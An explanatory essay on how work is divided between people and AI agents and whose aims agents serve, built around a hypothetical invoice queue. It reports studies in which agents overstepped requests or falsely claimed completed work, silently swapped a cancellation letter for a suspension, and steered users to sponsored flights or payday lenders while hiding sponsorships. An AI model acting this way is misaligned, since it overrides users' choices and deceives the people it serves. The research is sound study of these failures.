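# Dividing work between people and AI agents, and whose objectives the agents should serve

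## What it means to delegate work to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The tools are software functions that let the agent search a database, send an email, edit a file or make a payment. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the model chooses each action based on the result of the last one. People now give agents work they would once have done themselves or passed to a colleague, especially in programming, but also in research and office administration.

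Anyone who hands over work in this way faces two questions. The first is which tasks the agent should do alone, which it should do with a person, and which should stay with the person. The second is whose aims the agent should serve and what those aims are. An agent often acts for several parties at once, and they may want different things or may never have said fully what they want. Engineers and psychologists were studying how to split tasks between people and machines long before language models existed. The question of aims belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to an older branch of economics that studies how one party gets another to act in its interest. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, as a small office example shows.

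### An invoice queue and the people around it

In a hypothetical example, Mara, a buyer at a small manufacturer, has 200 supplier invoices to process. She opens an agent that her employer rents from a software vendor and types "clear these invoices". For 170 of them, the price and quantity match both the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. The other 30 need judgement. Fourteen show a higher price than agreed, nine are for full orders that arrived only in part, four look like duplicates, and three list a new bank account, which may be a routine change or a fraud. The agent can read the purchasing records, write to suppliers and schedule payments.

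Mara is the *user*, the person who gives the agent its task. The vendor is the *deployer*, the business that offers the agent. It buys access to the underlying language model from the *developer*, the company that trained it. A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, a category that can overlap with the other three. Mara's employer is a principal even though nobody else there has written to the agent, because the money and the debts are the company's. The vendor also has a say, because its standing instructions reach the agent before Mara's request, though people disagree about how much weight its wishes deserve. The suppliers are *third parties* because the agent's actions affect them but it does not act for them.

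These parties want different things. Mara wants an empty queue by Friday and no blame for a bad payment. Her employer wants to pay only what it owes, as late as the terms allow. The vendor charges a fee for every invoice the agent completes without human help, so it earns more when the agent refers fewer of them back. The suppliers want full payment soon. "Clear" could mean paying every invoice, getting each one out of the queue by paying or rejecting it, or finding out what happened in each case and settling it properly. All three readings lead to the same payment for the 170 matching invoices, though the date may vary, but they lead to different actions for the other 30.

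### How delegation differs from using a tool

Delegation means handing over a task along with some authority to decide how to do it. That authority distinguishes delegation from using a tool. Suppose the accounts software had a rule to pay any invoice within one per cent of the order price. Whoever wrote the rule decided every case in advance, and the software only applies it. Mara's three words leave most of the decisions to the agent.

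Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, argue that this gap is unavoidable. People delegate through short instructions in everyday language, so the agent has to interpret the request, choose the steps and decide what to report back. A chatbot gives information and leaves the acting to the person. Older automated systems did act, but within a fixed set of actions and a fixed workflow. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, say that agents differ because their path is settled during the work. A supplier's reply on Tuesday might send Mara's agent into old emails, where it finds a promised discount and disputes three further invoices, which nobody had planned on Monday. Lou and colleagues add that an agent can change between jobs, since the developer may update the model, the deployer may change its instructions, and its memory of past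 sessions may alter what it looks up. An agent's good record on last month's invoices is therefore weaker evidence of how it will handle this month's than the same record would be for a fixed rule.

Researchers disagree about whether responsibility passes to an agent along with the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation broadly, as decisions about allocating tasks that also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries and some mechanism for trust. This definition mostly excludes jobs simple enough for a software subroutine, and it extends to agents that pursue any number of sub-goals without asking permission. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) leaves responsibility with the human. It uses *ownership* for the tie between an agent and the human who answers for it, and *delegation* for giving the agent a permission limited in scope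 and time. For example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. She remains accountable for the agent after the permission expires.

The narrower account fits Mara's office better. If the agent pays a fraudster, it cannot refund the money or lose its job, and her employer bears the loss no matter how much authority the agent had. The broader account makes more sense when the task goes to a firm that can sign a contract, such as the vendor.

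An agent with discretion can fail in a way that a tool cannot. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and, with the help of a language model, found 4,367 that described what they call a delegation failure. They included cases in which the agent went beyond the request, took a serious step without approval, or claimed to have done something it had not, but left out cases in which it could not solve the problem. Reddit posters are self-selected and the largest of these communities lean towards programming, so the count doesn't measure how common such failures are. The posts do show that an agent can be competent at a task and still fail the person who assigned it. Pochampally and colleagues, whom Mittal and colleagues cite, found that people often regret delegating when an agent oversteps its authority, even when they rate the finished output a success.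 In a separate study of 73 experienced users, the failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Mara would also have trouble noticing an invoice that the agent had wrongly paid, because it leaves the queue just as a correct one does.

*Automation* and *augmentation* describe who does the work. In automation, the agent does the task and the person at most receives the result. In augmentation, the person still does part of the task, with the agent's help. Neither word means the same as delegation. The one-per-cent rule automates payment but delegates nothing. An agent that chooses how to investigate the fourteen overcharges, then leaves each decision to Mara, has real discretion even though she still does part of the task. The label also depends on whether one considers each invoice or the whole queue. If the agent pays 170 invoices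 alone and prepares 30 for Mara, most of the invoices are automated, but the queue as a whole is augmented. Engineers grade such mixtures on scales called levels of automation.

### What agents can do in late 2026

How much Mara can sensibly hand over depends partly on how much an agent can finish. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, counted in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes with a given probability, usually one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and for most tasks the geometric mean of their successful times becomes its length. The agent then attempts the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon, the curve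 has the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. An 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

By this measure, agents have advanced very quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the best model of the time at about 50 minutes. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,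 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It finds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are still improving rapidly and are becoming harder to measure. Results on everyday work are more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By type of work, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Models are weaker on tasks where it takes judgement to tell whether they have succeeded. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two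 in the title, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

A ten-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long an agent works unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Mara's queue of 200 invoices would take her almost 17 hours at five minutes each, but METR would count it as a five-minute task done 200 times, because anyone could split the pile among many workers.

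With 200 invoices, reliability on each one matters more than the horizon. If the agent handled each invoice correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, Mara could expect two mistakes, and the chance of no mistakes would be about 13%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The errors also probably would not be independent. GPT-5, one of the models METR tested, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If invoices follow the same pattern, the errors will be concentrated in particular kinds of invoice, and a spot check of the easy ones will miss them.

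The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the figures from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

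Naam makes a harsher criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the companies' own data to argue that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures describe work inside two AI companies, so they do not refute METR's benchmark, which measures something else. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained and come with clear instructions and a success test that a computer can run. Naam also had to adjust the OpenAI figure upwards, partly because researchers may have given the agents ambiguous tasks. Mara's request, unlike a benchmark task, does not spell out its aim, and a long time horizon is no evidence that an agent will guess that aim correctly.

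### Why the division of work and the choice of aim depend on each other

If the goal is to empty the queue by Friday, the agent should take all 200 invoices. If the goal is to pay no more than the company owes, the agent should pay the 170 that match and gather evidence on the rest for Mara to decide, and someone should phone the three suppliers that have new bank details, using numbers the company already has. One of the fourteen overcharges might come from the only firm that makes a part the factory needs. If the employer cares most about keeping that supplier, Mara should probably phone the firm herself, even if the agent could write a good letter, because a personal call may matter more to the supplier than the disputed sum. The agent's abilities are the same in all these cases, so Mara could not have chosen a division of work from a list of what it does well.

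The dependence also runs the other way, because the agent has more to settle about the aim as its share of the work grows.

| Work the agent receives | What it must settle for itself |
|---|---|
| Copy amounts and dates into the ledger | Almost nothing, since a correct copy suits everyone |
| Pay the invoices that match | How small a difference still counts as a match; whether to pay now or on the due date |
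| Resolve the 30 that do not match | When a supplier's goodwill is worth an overcharge; what proof is enough for a new bank account |
| Run the company's payments from month to month | Which suppliers matter most; how much cash to hold back; what Mara needs to hear about |

Mara could shrink the right-hand column by writing more instructions. Some are worth writing, such as a ban on paying into a new account without a phone call. But each rule takes her time, and she has to foresee the case it covers. If she wrote one for every case, she would have made all the judgements herself and turned the agent back into a tool. Otherwise, the agent has to work out part of her aim from what she says and does. Researchers model this problem as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows.

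Fixing the aim before dividing the work is reasonable for copying figures into a ledger. It works less well for the overcharges, because Mara may have no view on whether to accept a two per cent overcharge from a reliable supplier until she sees one on an invoice. If the agent deals with all of these and reports only that the queue is clear, she never sees one, and the company ends up with a policy on overcharges that nobody there chose.

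## What counts as a person's objective

Someone has to decide what counts as Mara's aim before an agent can work it out. Her words, habits and welfare can point to different payments, and researchers have proposed each as what an AI system should follow.

### Five things an agent might follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares the main proposals for what a single agent should follow when it serves a single person. The agent could follow the person's literal *instruction* or the *intention* behind it. It could follow the preferences their behaviour shows (*revealed preferences*) or the preferences they would have if they were rational and knew the relevant facts (*informed preferences*). Or it could serve their *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for them.

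One of Mara's fourteen overcharged invoices is enough to show how the five differ. Suppose its price is two per cent above the agreed price. For the past year Mara has approved every overcharge of this size, because a dispute takes her an hour. She does not know that this supplier has overcharged on every order since January, or that the agent could write the complaint in a minute. She also hopes to be promoted to a job in which she would negotiate with suppliers herself.

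| What the agent follows | What it does with the invoice |
|---|---|
| Instruction ("clear these invoices") | Gets it out of the queue by any route, even by rejecting it unread |
| Intention | Settles it properly by Friday, if it can tell what "properly" means here |
| Revealed preferences | Pays it, as Mara always has |
| Informed preferences | Disputes it, along with the earlier overcharges |
| Interests | Gathers the evidence and leaves the dispute to Mara, who needs the practice |

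Gabriel finds none of the five sufficient. Following literal instructions fails the way King Midas's wish did, when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Following the intention avoids this problem, but an intention may be based on a mistake or not cover the case at hand. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Mara intends to settle the invoice properly, but her plan may not yet include anything about two per cent.

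An agent can observe the behaviour behind revealed preferences, but many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Mara's year of approvals fits a buyer who doesn't mind small overcharges as well as it fits one who minds them but has no time. Her approvals also reveal little about what she would want in a rare situation, such as a fraud. Gabriel adds that people sometimes choose things that harm them, and that people learn to want less when they have had little. If a former manager never backed Mara in a dispute, she may have stopped wanting to start one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

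Acting on Mara's informed preferences would correct for her ignorance of the pattern since January. But nobody can observe those preferences directly, so the agent has to estimate them by adjusting what it does observe. A well-informed person can also still want to harm themselves or someone else. Acting on a person's interests avoids more of the self-harm, and people agree more about what makes a life go well than about which aims are rational. But Mara's interests alone don't determine what the agent should do, since it might be in her interest to hide a bad payment from her employer.

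Gabriel therefore adds a sixth candidate, *values*, under which the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Moral principles can still let the person direct the agent, within limits that protect others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this notion is too vague to put into practice. The paper defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. By this definition, treating small suppliers fairly could be one of Mara's values, but a short queue probably could not.

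### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The candidates also differ in how much of Mara's life the agent would have to understand. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the two ends of the range in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. In *narrow* value learning, the system learns a person's immediate goals and the standards they follow in pursuing them, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct errors that the person would recognise as errors. In *ambitious* value learning, it learns what the person wants over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it if they died tomorrow. It might spend months or years on goals quite different from the ones they would have chosen, if its goals would better achieve what they really want.

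An agent that infers only narrow goals would learn that Mara wants each invoice settled by Friday without an argument, while a more ambitious one might conclude that she wants a different career and reorganise her week around it.

Christiano considers the ambitious version much harder, because it needs answers to questions on which people are uncertain or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. He suspects that in many such cases the person wants no single thing, and he thinks it unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version's weakness is that correcting small errors makes little use of a sufficiently capable machine's ability to make far better long-term plans than people can.

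He still expects narrow learning to achieve more than it first appears to. People's nearer goals include keeping control of their AI systems and better understanding their own wants, and a system can help with both without a complete theory of human values. It can also help people avoid mistakes in their own deliberation, so that they make better long-term plans themselves. For a queue of invoices, the narrow version covers nearly everything Mara needs. The exception is the promotion she hopes for, because an agent that knows only about Friday's deadline will handle every dispute for her.

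### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that aligning an agent with a person means satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible. They call this idea *preferentist*. Part of their criticism concerns how engineers represent preferences. The usual form is a reward function R, which gives a single number to each action a in each situation s. The value of a whole course of action ξ is then the sum over its T steps:

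U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

A sum of this kind handles promises badly. If Mara told a supplier in March that she would pay early, in May, the value of doing so depends on that promise, so the engineer has to remember to include it when describing her situation in May. Giving each option a single number also requires that people can always rank two options or call them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this, using the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

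They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. A record that Mara preferred to pay does not include her reason. If she paid because the supplier was small and struggling, her choice does not show how she would treat a large one. If she paid because disputes are slow, she no longer has that reason once the agent can write the letter. An agent that has learned only the preference cannot tell these cases apart, and will apply it to invoices where it does not hold.

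People's preferences also change. When they change because a person has learned more, the agent can aim at what that person would want once informed. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to bad circumstances, and then the later ones may be no better informed than the earlier ones. Worse, a system that seeks high reward across many requests has an incentive to influence which requests it gets. It would earn more reward if Mara asked for an empty queue than if she asked for a fair settlement of every dispute.

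Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They would instead have a general-purpose assistant follow the standards of its role and act as a good assistant would. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what the person wants. If two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without picking one for them. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm others. In their view, developers already do something similar, because the people who rate a model's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they want for themselves.

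This account explains what goes wrong when an agent treats Mara's habits as orders. It is less useful for deciding what to do about the invoice, because two good assistants could disagree about whether two per cent is worth a letter, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the exact standards for society to settle. The agent would still have to learn Mara's preferences, but it would use them as evidence about how to help her.

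### Should an agent serve the latent objective?

A *latent objective* is what a person is trying to achieve, including the part they have not stated. The argument for serving it, even against the instruction, runs as follows:

1. A person who gives an instruction has an aim that they want it to serve.
2. The instruction leaves out part of that aim, so the two sometimes call for different actions.
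3. The agent can work out the aim well enough to act on it.
4. Where the two differ, the person wants the agent to serve the aim.
5. Therefore, where the two differ, the agent should serve the aim.

There is good evidence that people leave out objectives that matter to them. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), participants listed their objectives for important decisions. They omitted nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. A case study of strategic decisions at a technology firm gave the same result. However, someone who accepts an objective on seeing it may not have held it before. People at work also confuse goals with outputs, according to *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration* (Tankelevitch and Rintel, 2026). An empty queue, for example,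 is an output.

Whether the agent can work out a person's aim depends largely on how it makes inferences. But any method would face some difficulty because, as Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, the evidence is mostly about what a person has already done, while a goal is about what they want to happen next.

The premise that there is an aim to find is shakier. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of someone who wants an essay about a hard lesson. They dislike the first draft but cannot say what tone they want, so it is no use asking them. Only after one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant do they realise that they want something restrained but still personal. Kim and colleagues represent the person's intents at turn t as a set I_t that grows during the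 conversation:

I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

A simulated user adds an intent to the set when the assistant asks about it directly or shows something that satisfies it, and sometimes after the assistant has come close several times. The researchers trained small language models to help simulated users of this kind. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, participants were more satisfied and spent less time with the resulting model.

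The simulated users began with complete aims because the researchers built each user's intents from a finished piece of work, so these results do not show that real people have complete aims for an assistant to discover. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may construct their intents during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want. If Mara forms her view of small overcharges by reading the agent's summary, she had no earlier view for the agent to serve, and the summary's wording may affect which view she forms.

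Even when a person has an aim, it can change during the work. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes users who reveal a further detail, which leaves the aim unchanged, from users who revise a detail or switch to a related task. The researchers turned standard test problems into conversations with two of each kind of change. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 86% to 80% on software tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two percentage points on the software tasks. Unlike Mara's work, each conversation ended in a request whose correct answer the researchers already knew.

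Circumstances sometimes force a person to change their goal. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of how agents deal with users, includes goals that turn out to be impossible. For example, a customer wants to exchange a shirt for a larger size that is out of stock, so the agent needs a new goal from the user. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) reports that existing tools tend to choose one interpretation of what the user wants and act on it. It suggests keeping several interpretations, with a probability for each, so that users can return to an earlier one.

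Mara may also want two things at once: to finish today and to learn how to handle disputes. Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school, treats such conflicts as normal in a white paper summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. In his example, a finance chief preparing for an earnings call wants to question the company's assumptions but, tired and late at night, wants only to clear seventeen open decisions. An agent told to clear them serves the second aim rather than the first. Schrage proposes a written charter that states which of a person's interests the agent may represent and what it must refer back to the person, and a holding stage in which the person can see a decision and the reasons for it before the agent acts. His approach is theoretical, and how much Mara would learn from the disputes is an empirical question. But better inference about what she wants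 would not by itself resolve her conflict, because she has both aims and someone has to choose between them.

### The risk of paternalism

The remaining premise is that people want their aim served even when that means going against their instruction. This can be criticised as *paternalism*, which means overriding a person's choice for their own good. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system for inferring users' motivations, identifies paternalism as a risk. It also warns that AI systems often phrase their output in an authoritative way that hides the judgements behind it.

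*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested what happens when a new instruction contradicts an assistant's picture of the user. Six language models each discussed a personnel decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then asked for a message that went against the position they had reached together. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs, and 71 of those messages contained unrequested changes, such as an added apology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered the message in 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times.

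A second experiment measured the effect on people. In an invented scenario, 360 participants backed a startup, later decided to withdraw, and told an assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant's replies were scripted. For 60 participants, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it did not mention the difference. Forty-five of them (75%) sent that letter, and 11 of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The number who sent it may have been higher because participants could request changes but could not edit the letter themselves. Participants in this group were no more likely to feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds than those whose assistant had obeyed.

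Yang also reports that, of the 60 people whose assistant wrote the cancellation letter as asked, 26 said at the end that they favoured suspension. A defender of latent objectives could argue that a suspension letter would have suited those 26 better than what they asked for. But it would have been wrong for the other 34, and an assistant that switches the letter without telling the user gives neither group a clear chance to decide.

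The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that an agent should use its best estimate of the person's aim to interpret an instruction and fill its gaps. If the estimate conflicts with a clear and permissible instruction, the agent should say so and let the person choose. Molinaro and colleagues likewise hold that a goal inferred from behaviour should not automatically have the same status as one the person has endorsed. They cite an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals that were equally relevant and better formulated. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models applies a similar rule to programming. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them.

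People can also give an agent permission in advance to hold them to an aim. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn how a project fitted together and told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Mara could tell her agent on Monday to leave two disputes a week for her to handle. If the agent reminded her of that rule on a busy Friday, it would be acting on her authority, provided she had a clear way to cancel the rule.

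## Whose objectives an agent should serve when they conflict

An agent that understood Mara perfectly would still need a rule for when its other principals want something else. Suppose the vendor signs up some of the suppliers as partners, who pay it a one per cent commission on every invoice the agent settles. The vendor then tells the agent to favour partners, in standing instructions that Mara cannot see. Three of the fourteen overcharged invoices come from partners. If the agent obeys, it pays those three in full and disputes the other eleven. The vendor collects its commission and Mara's queue gets shorter, but her employer overpays, and the agent treats the other suppliers more strictly than their competitors.

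Whether the agent should obey depends on whom it should serve. It could serve the user alone, follow a ranking of its principals, aim at the good of society, or serve the user within limits set by the law and duties to third parties.

### Loyalty to the user

Mara lets the agent read her records and spend the company's money because she has no time to do the work herself. For the same reason, she is unlikely to check whether it also serves someone else, so an agent that secretly does can harm her more than an openly biased adviser would. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022) use the term *direct alignment* when an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals.

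Agency law, the rules for people who act for others, already imposes a *duty of loyalty* of this kind. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with work for the principal, unless the principal knows the relevant facts and consents. A human purchasing agent who secretly took the one per cent would breach that duty even if every invoice were correct.

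But the user doesn't always deserve the agent's loyalty, since an agent loyal only to Mara might help her hide a bad payment from her employer. Strict loyalty to the user would also rule out some useful products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, includes the example of a maths tutor whose deployer has told it to give hints but not answers. When a student tells it to ignore that instruction and solve the problem, the approved reply continues with hints, whereas a model loyal only to the student's request would give the solution.

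Outsiders also have reason to object to an agent that serves only its company. Such an agent would tell a supplier that a payment had already gone out if the lie kept cash in the company's account for another week.

### A ranked order of principals

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a ranking to settle such conflicts, though Anthropic's is looser. OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. *Root* rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. *System* rules come next, and only OpenAI can set them. Instructions from the deployer (OpenAI calls its business customers "developers") come third, followed by the user's. Guidelines on matters such as tone come last, and context alone can displace them. A higher instruction overrides a lower one, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. Web pages, tool results and quoted documents carry no authority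 unless a valid instruction gives them some, so the agent should treat a supplier's email demanding immediate payment as information, not an order. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this order to September 2025, and their summaries of later updates, the latest from August 2026, mention no change to it.

A ranking of whose instructions take priority makes a model's behaviour predictable. A deployer can build a product on the model knowing that users cannot override the deployer's instructions, and one model can serve a recipe app and a car dealer under different instructions. OpenAI gives deployers wide latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose those users to competitors.

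Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic, *operators* (its word for deployers) and users. Each generally gets more trust than the next, but the order is not strict. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer, and follow an odd instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not turn Claude against those users.

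Anthropic and OpenAI differ in which protections a deployer cannot remove. Under Anthropic's rules, whatever the deployer wants, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, manipulate users against their interests, or join in illegal acts against them, such as breaches of consumer protection law. OpenAI's fixed rules forbid, among other things, breaking the law and acting outside an agreed scope. They also forbid pursuing revenue for OpenAI or another model provider, though this ban does not mention revenue for the deployer.

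OpenAI also treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override them, so that they do not drift unnoticed. Under the ranking, a deployer can give that instruction. OpenAI promises never to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, and it encourages but does not require deployers to follow the same principles.

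The vendor's instruction to favour partners could mean several things, and the rankings treat them differently. In another example OpenAI approves, a customer asks a shop's agent for a competitor's product, and the agent steers them back to the shop's own. If Mara asks which of two equally good suppliers to reorder from, suggesting the partner looks much the same. Knowingly paying an overcharge is harder to justify, because it spends the employer's money against the purpose of the task. OpenAI's ranking puts the vendor above Mara, but its rules on scope and side effects weigh against paying. Anthropic's rules more clearly forbid it, since the vendor would be turning the agent against the people it works for.

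Ranking the parties an agent serves determines whose aim wins a conflict, but not whether that aim is acceptable, so it matters a great deal who ranks highest. Competition is also a weak check on hidden steering. Mara can leave a vendor whose agent annoys her, but if the agent drops a dispute and she never finds out, she won't leave over it.

### Experiments with sponsored products

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 23 models from seven families in a similar position. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. Its instructions disclosed the commission and suggested, but did not require, giving those airlines priority. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination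 of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsors at random each time so that a model's bias toward a brand could not explain the result.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and every model at least sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but the models often didn't mention that the alternative was sponsored. A third experiment tested ten models on a user in serious financial trouble. The instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

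| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship of an alternative it raised | Suggested the payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

A model can protect users' money without being open with them. Claude 4.5 Opus steered users to the sponsor least often of these four models and almost never steered them to the lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship.

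Models also favoured the sponsor more when the user seemed well off, in 64% of trials against 49% for users who seemed poor. To separate the influences, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth *w* from $400 to $200,000 and the commission rate *r* from 1% to 20%, and fitted this model of the choice:

p(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s)

Here c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored flight and the cheaper one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter α measures a model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. A positive β means that the extra cost makes the model less likely to recommend that flight, especially to a poorer user, while a positive γ means that a larger commission makes it more likely to do so. Most models responded to the user's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, which suggests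 that they were mostly following the deployer's suggestion and not calculating its profit. However, some models chose the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the more expensive one in 21% of trials on average.

Telling the model whom to serve helped in most cases. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. An employer that asks its vendor to add an instruction such as "act only in our interest" should therefore test whether the model follows it.

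Whether these results count as failures depends on whose aims the model ought to serve. Wu and colleagues judge the models by the user's welfare, and say that a model that tends to ignore the sponsor shows "moral override". A defender of ranked principals could answer that the other models did what their deployer suggested. But that doesn't excuse the concealment, because the deployer, as Wu and colleagues describe its instruction, asked the models to give the sponsor priority without asking them to hide anything. The experiments cannot show whether a model would favour a company without being instructed to. Newer models may also behave differently, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026.

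### Service to society at large

Mara, her employer and the vendor could all be content with an arrangement that harms other people. Korinek and Balwit use *social alignment* for the question of how an AI system affects larger groups, including through externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. If every buyer's agent served its principal by delaying each payment until the last permitted day, small suppliers would run short of cash. Making the agents more loyal to their principals would not solve this problem, because they cause it by serving their principals well.

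An agent that served society directly might pay the small suppliers early or report the vendor's commissions to a regulator. OpenAI rules out both unless someone with authority asks for them. Its models may consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when they interpret its rules, but they must not act on that aim independently or become enforcers of law or morality. OpenAI's reason is that a company that trained its models to obey only instructions the company considered good for society would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. It adds that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. Mara's agent, for example, might report a commission that her employer had agreed to in exchange for a lower fee.

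These are good reasons against letting each agent decide for itself what society needs. Society can still set rules that agents and companies must follow. Korinek and Balwit propose enforcing existing norms on the people who develop and operate AI systems, and writing new ones that apply to the systems directly. OpenAI also leaves some of these decisions to people. It monitors use automatically, and after human review it may refer cases of imminent serious physical harm to the police.

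### Loyalty limited by law and by duties to third parties

The fourth position holds that AI agents should favour their principal but should not deceive third parties, break the law or, on some accounts, reduce other people's power to shape their own affairs. Similarly, a lawyer must put the client's interests first but may not lie to the court to help the client.

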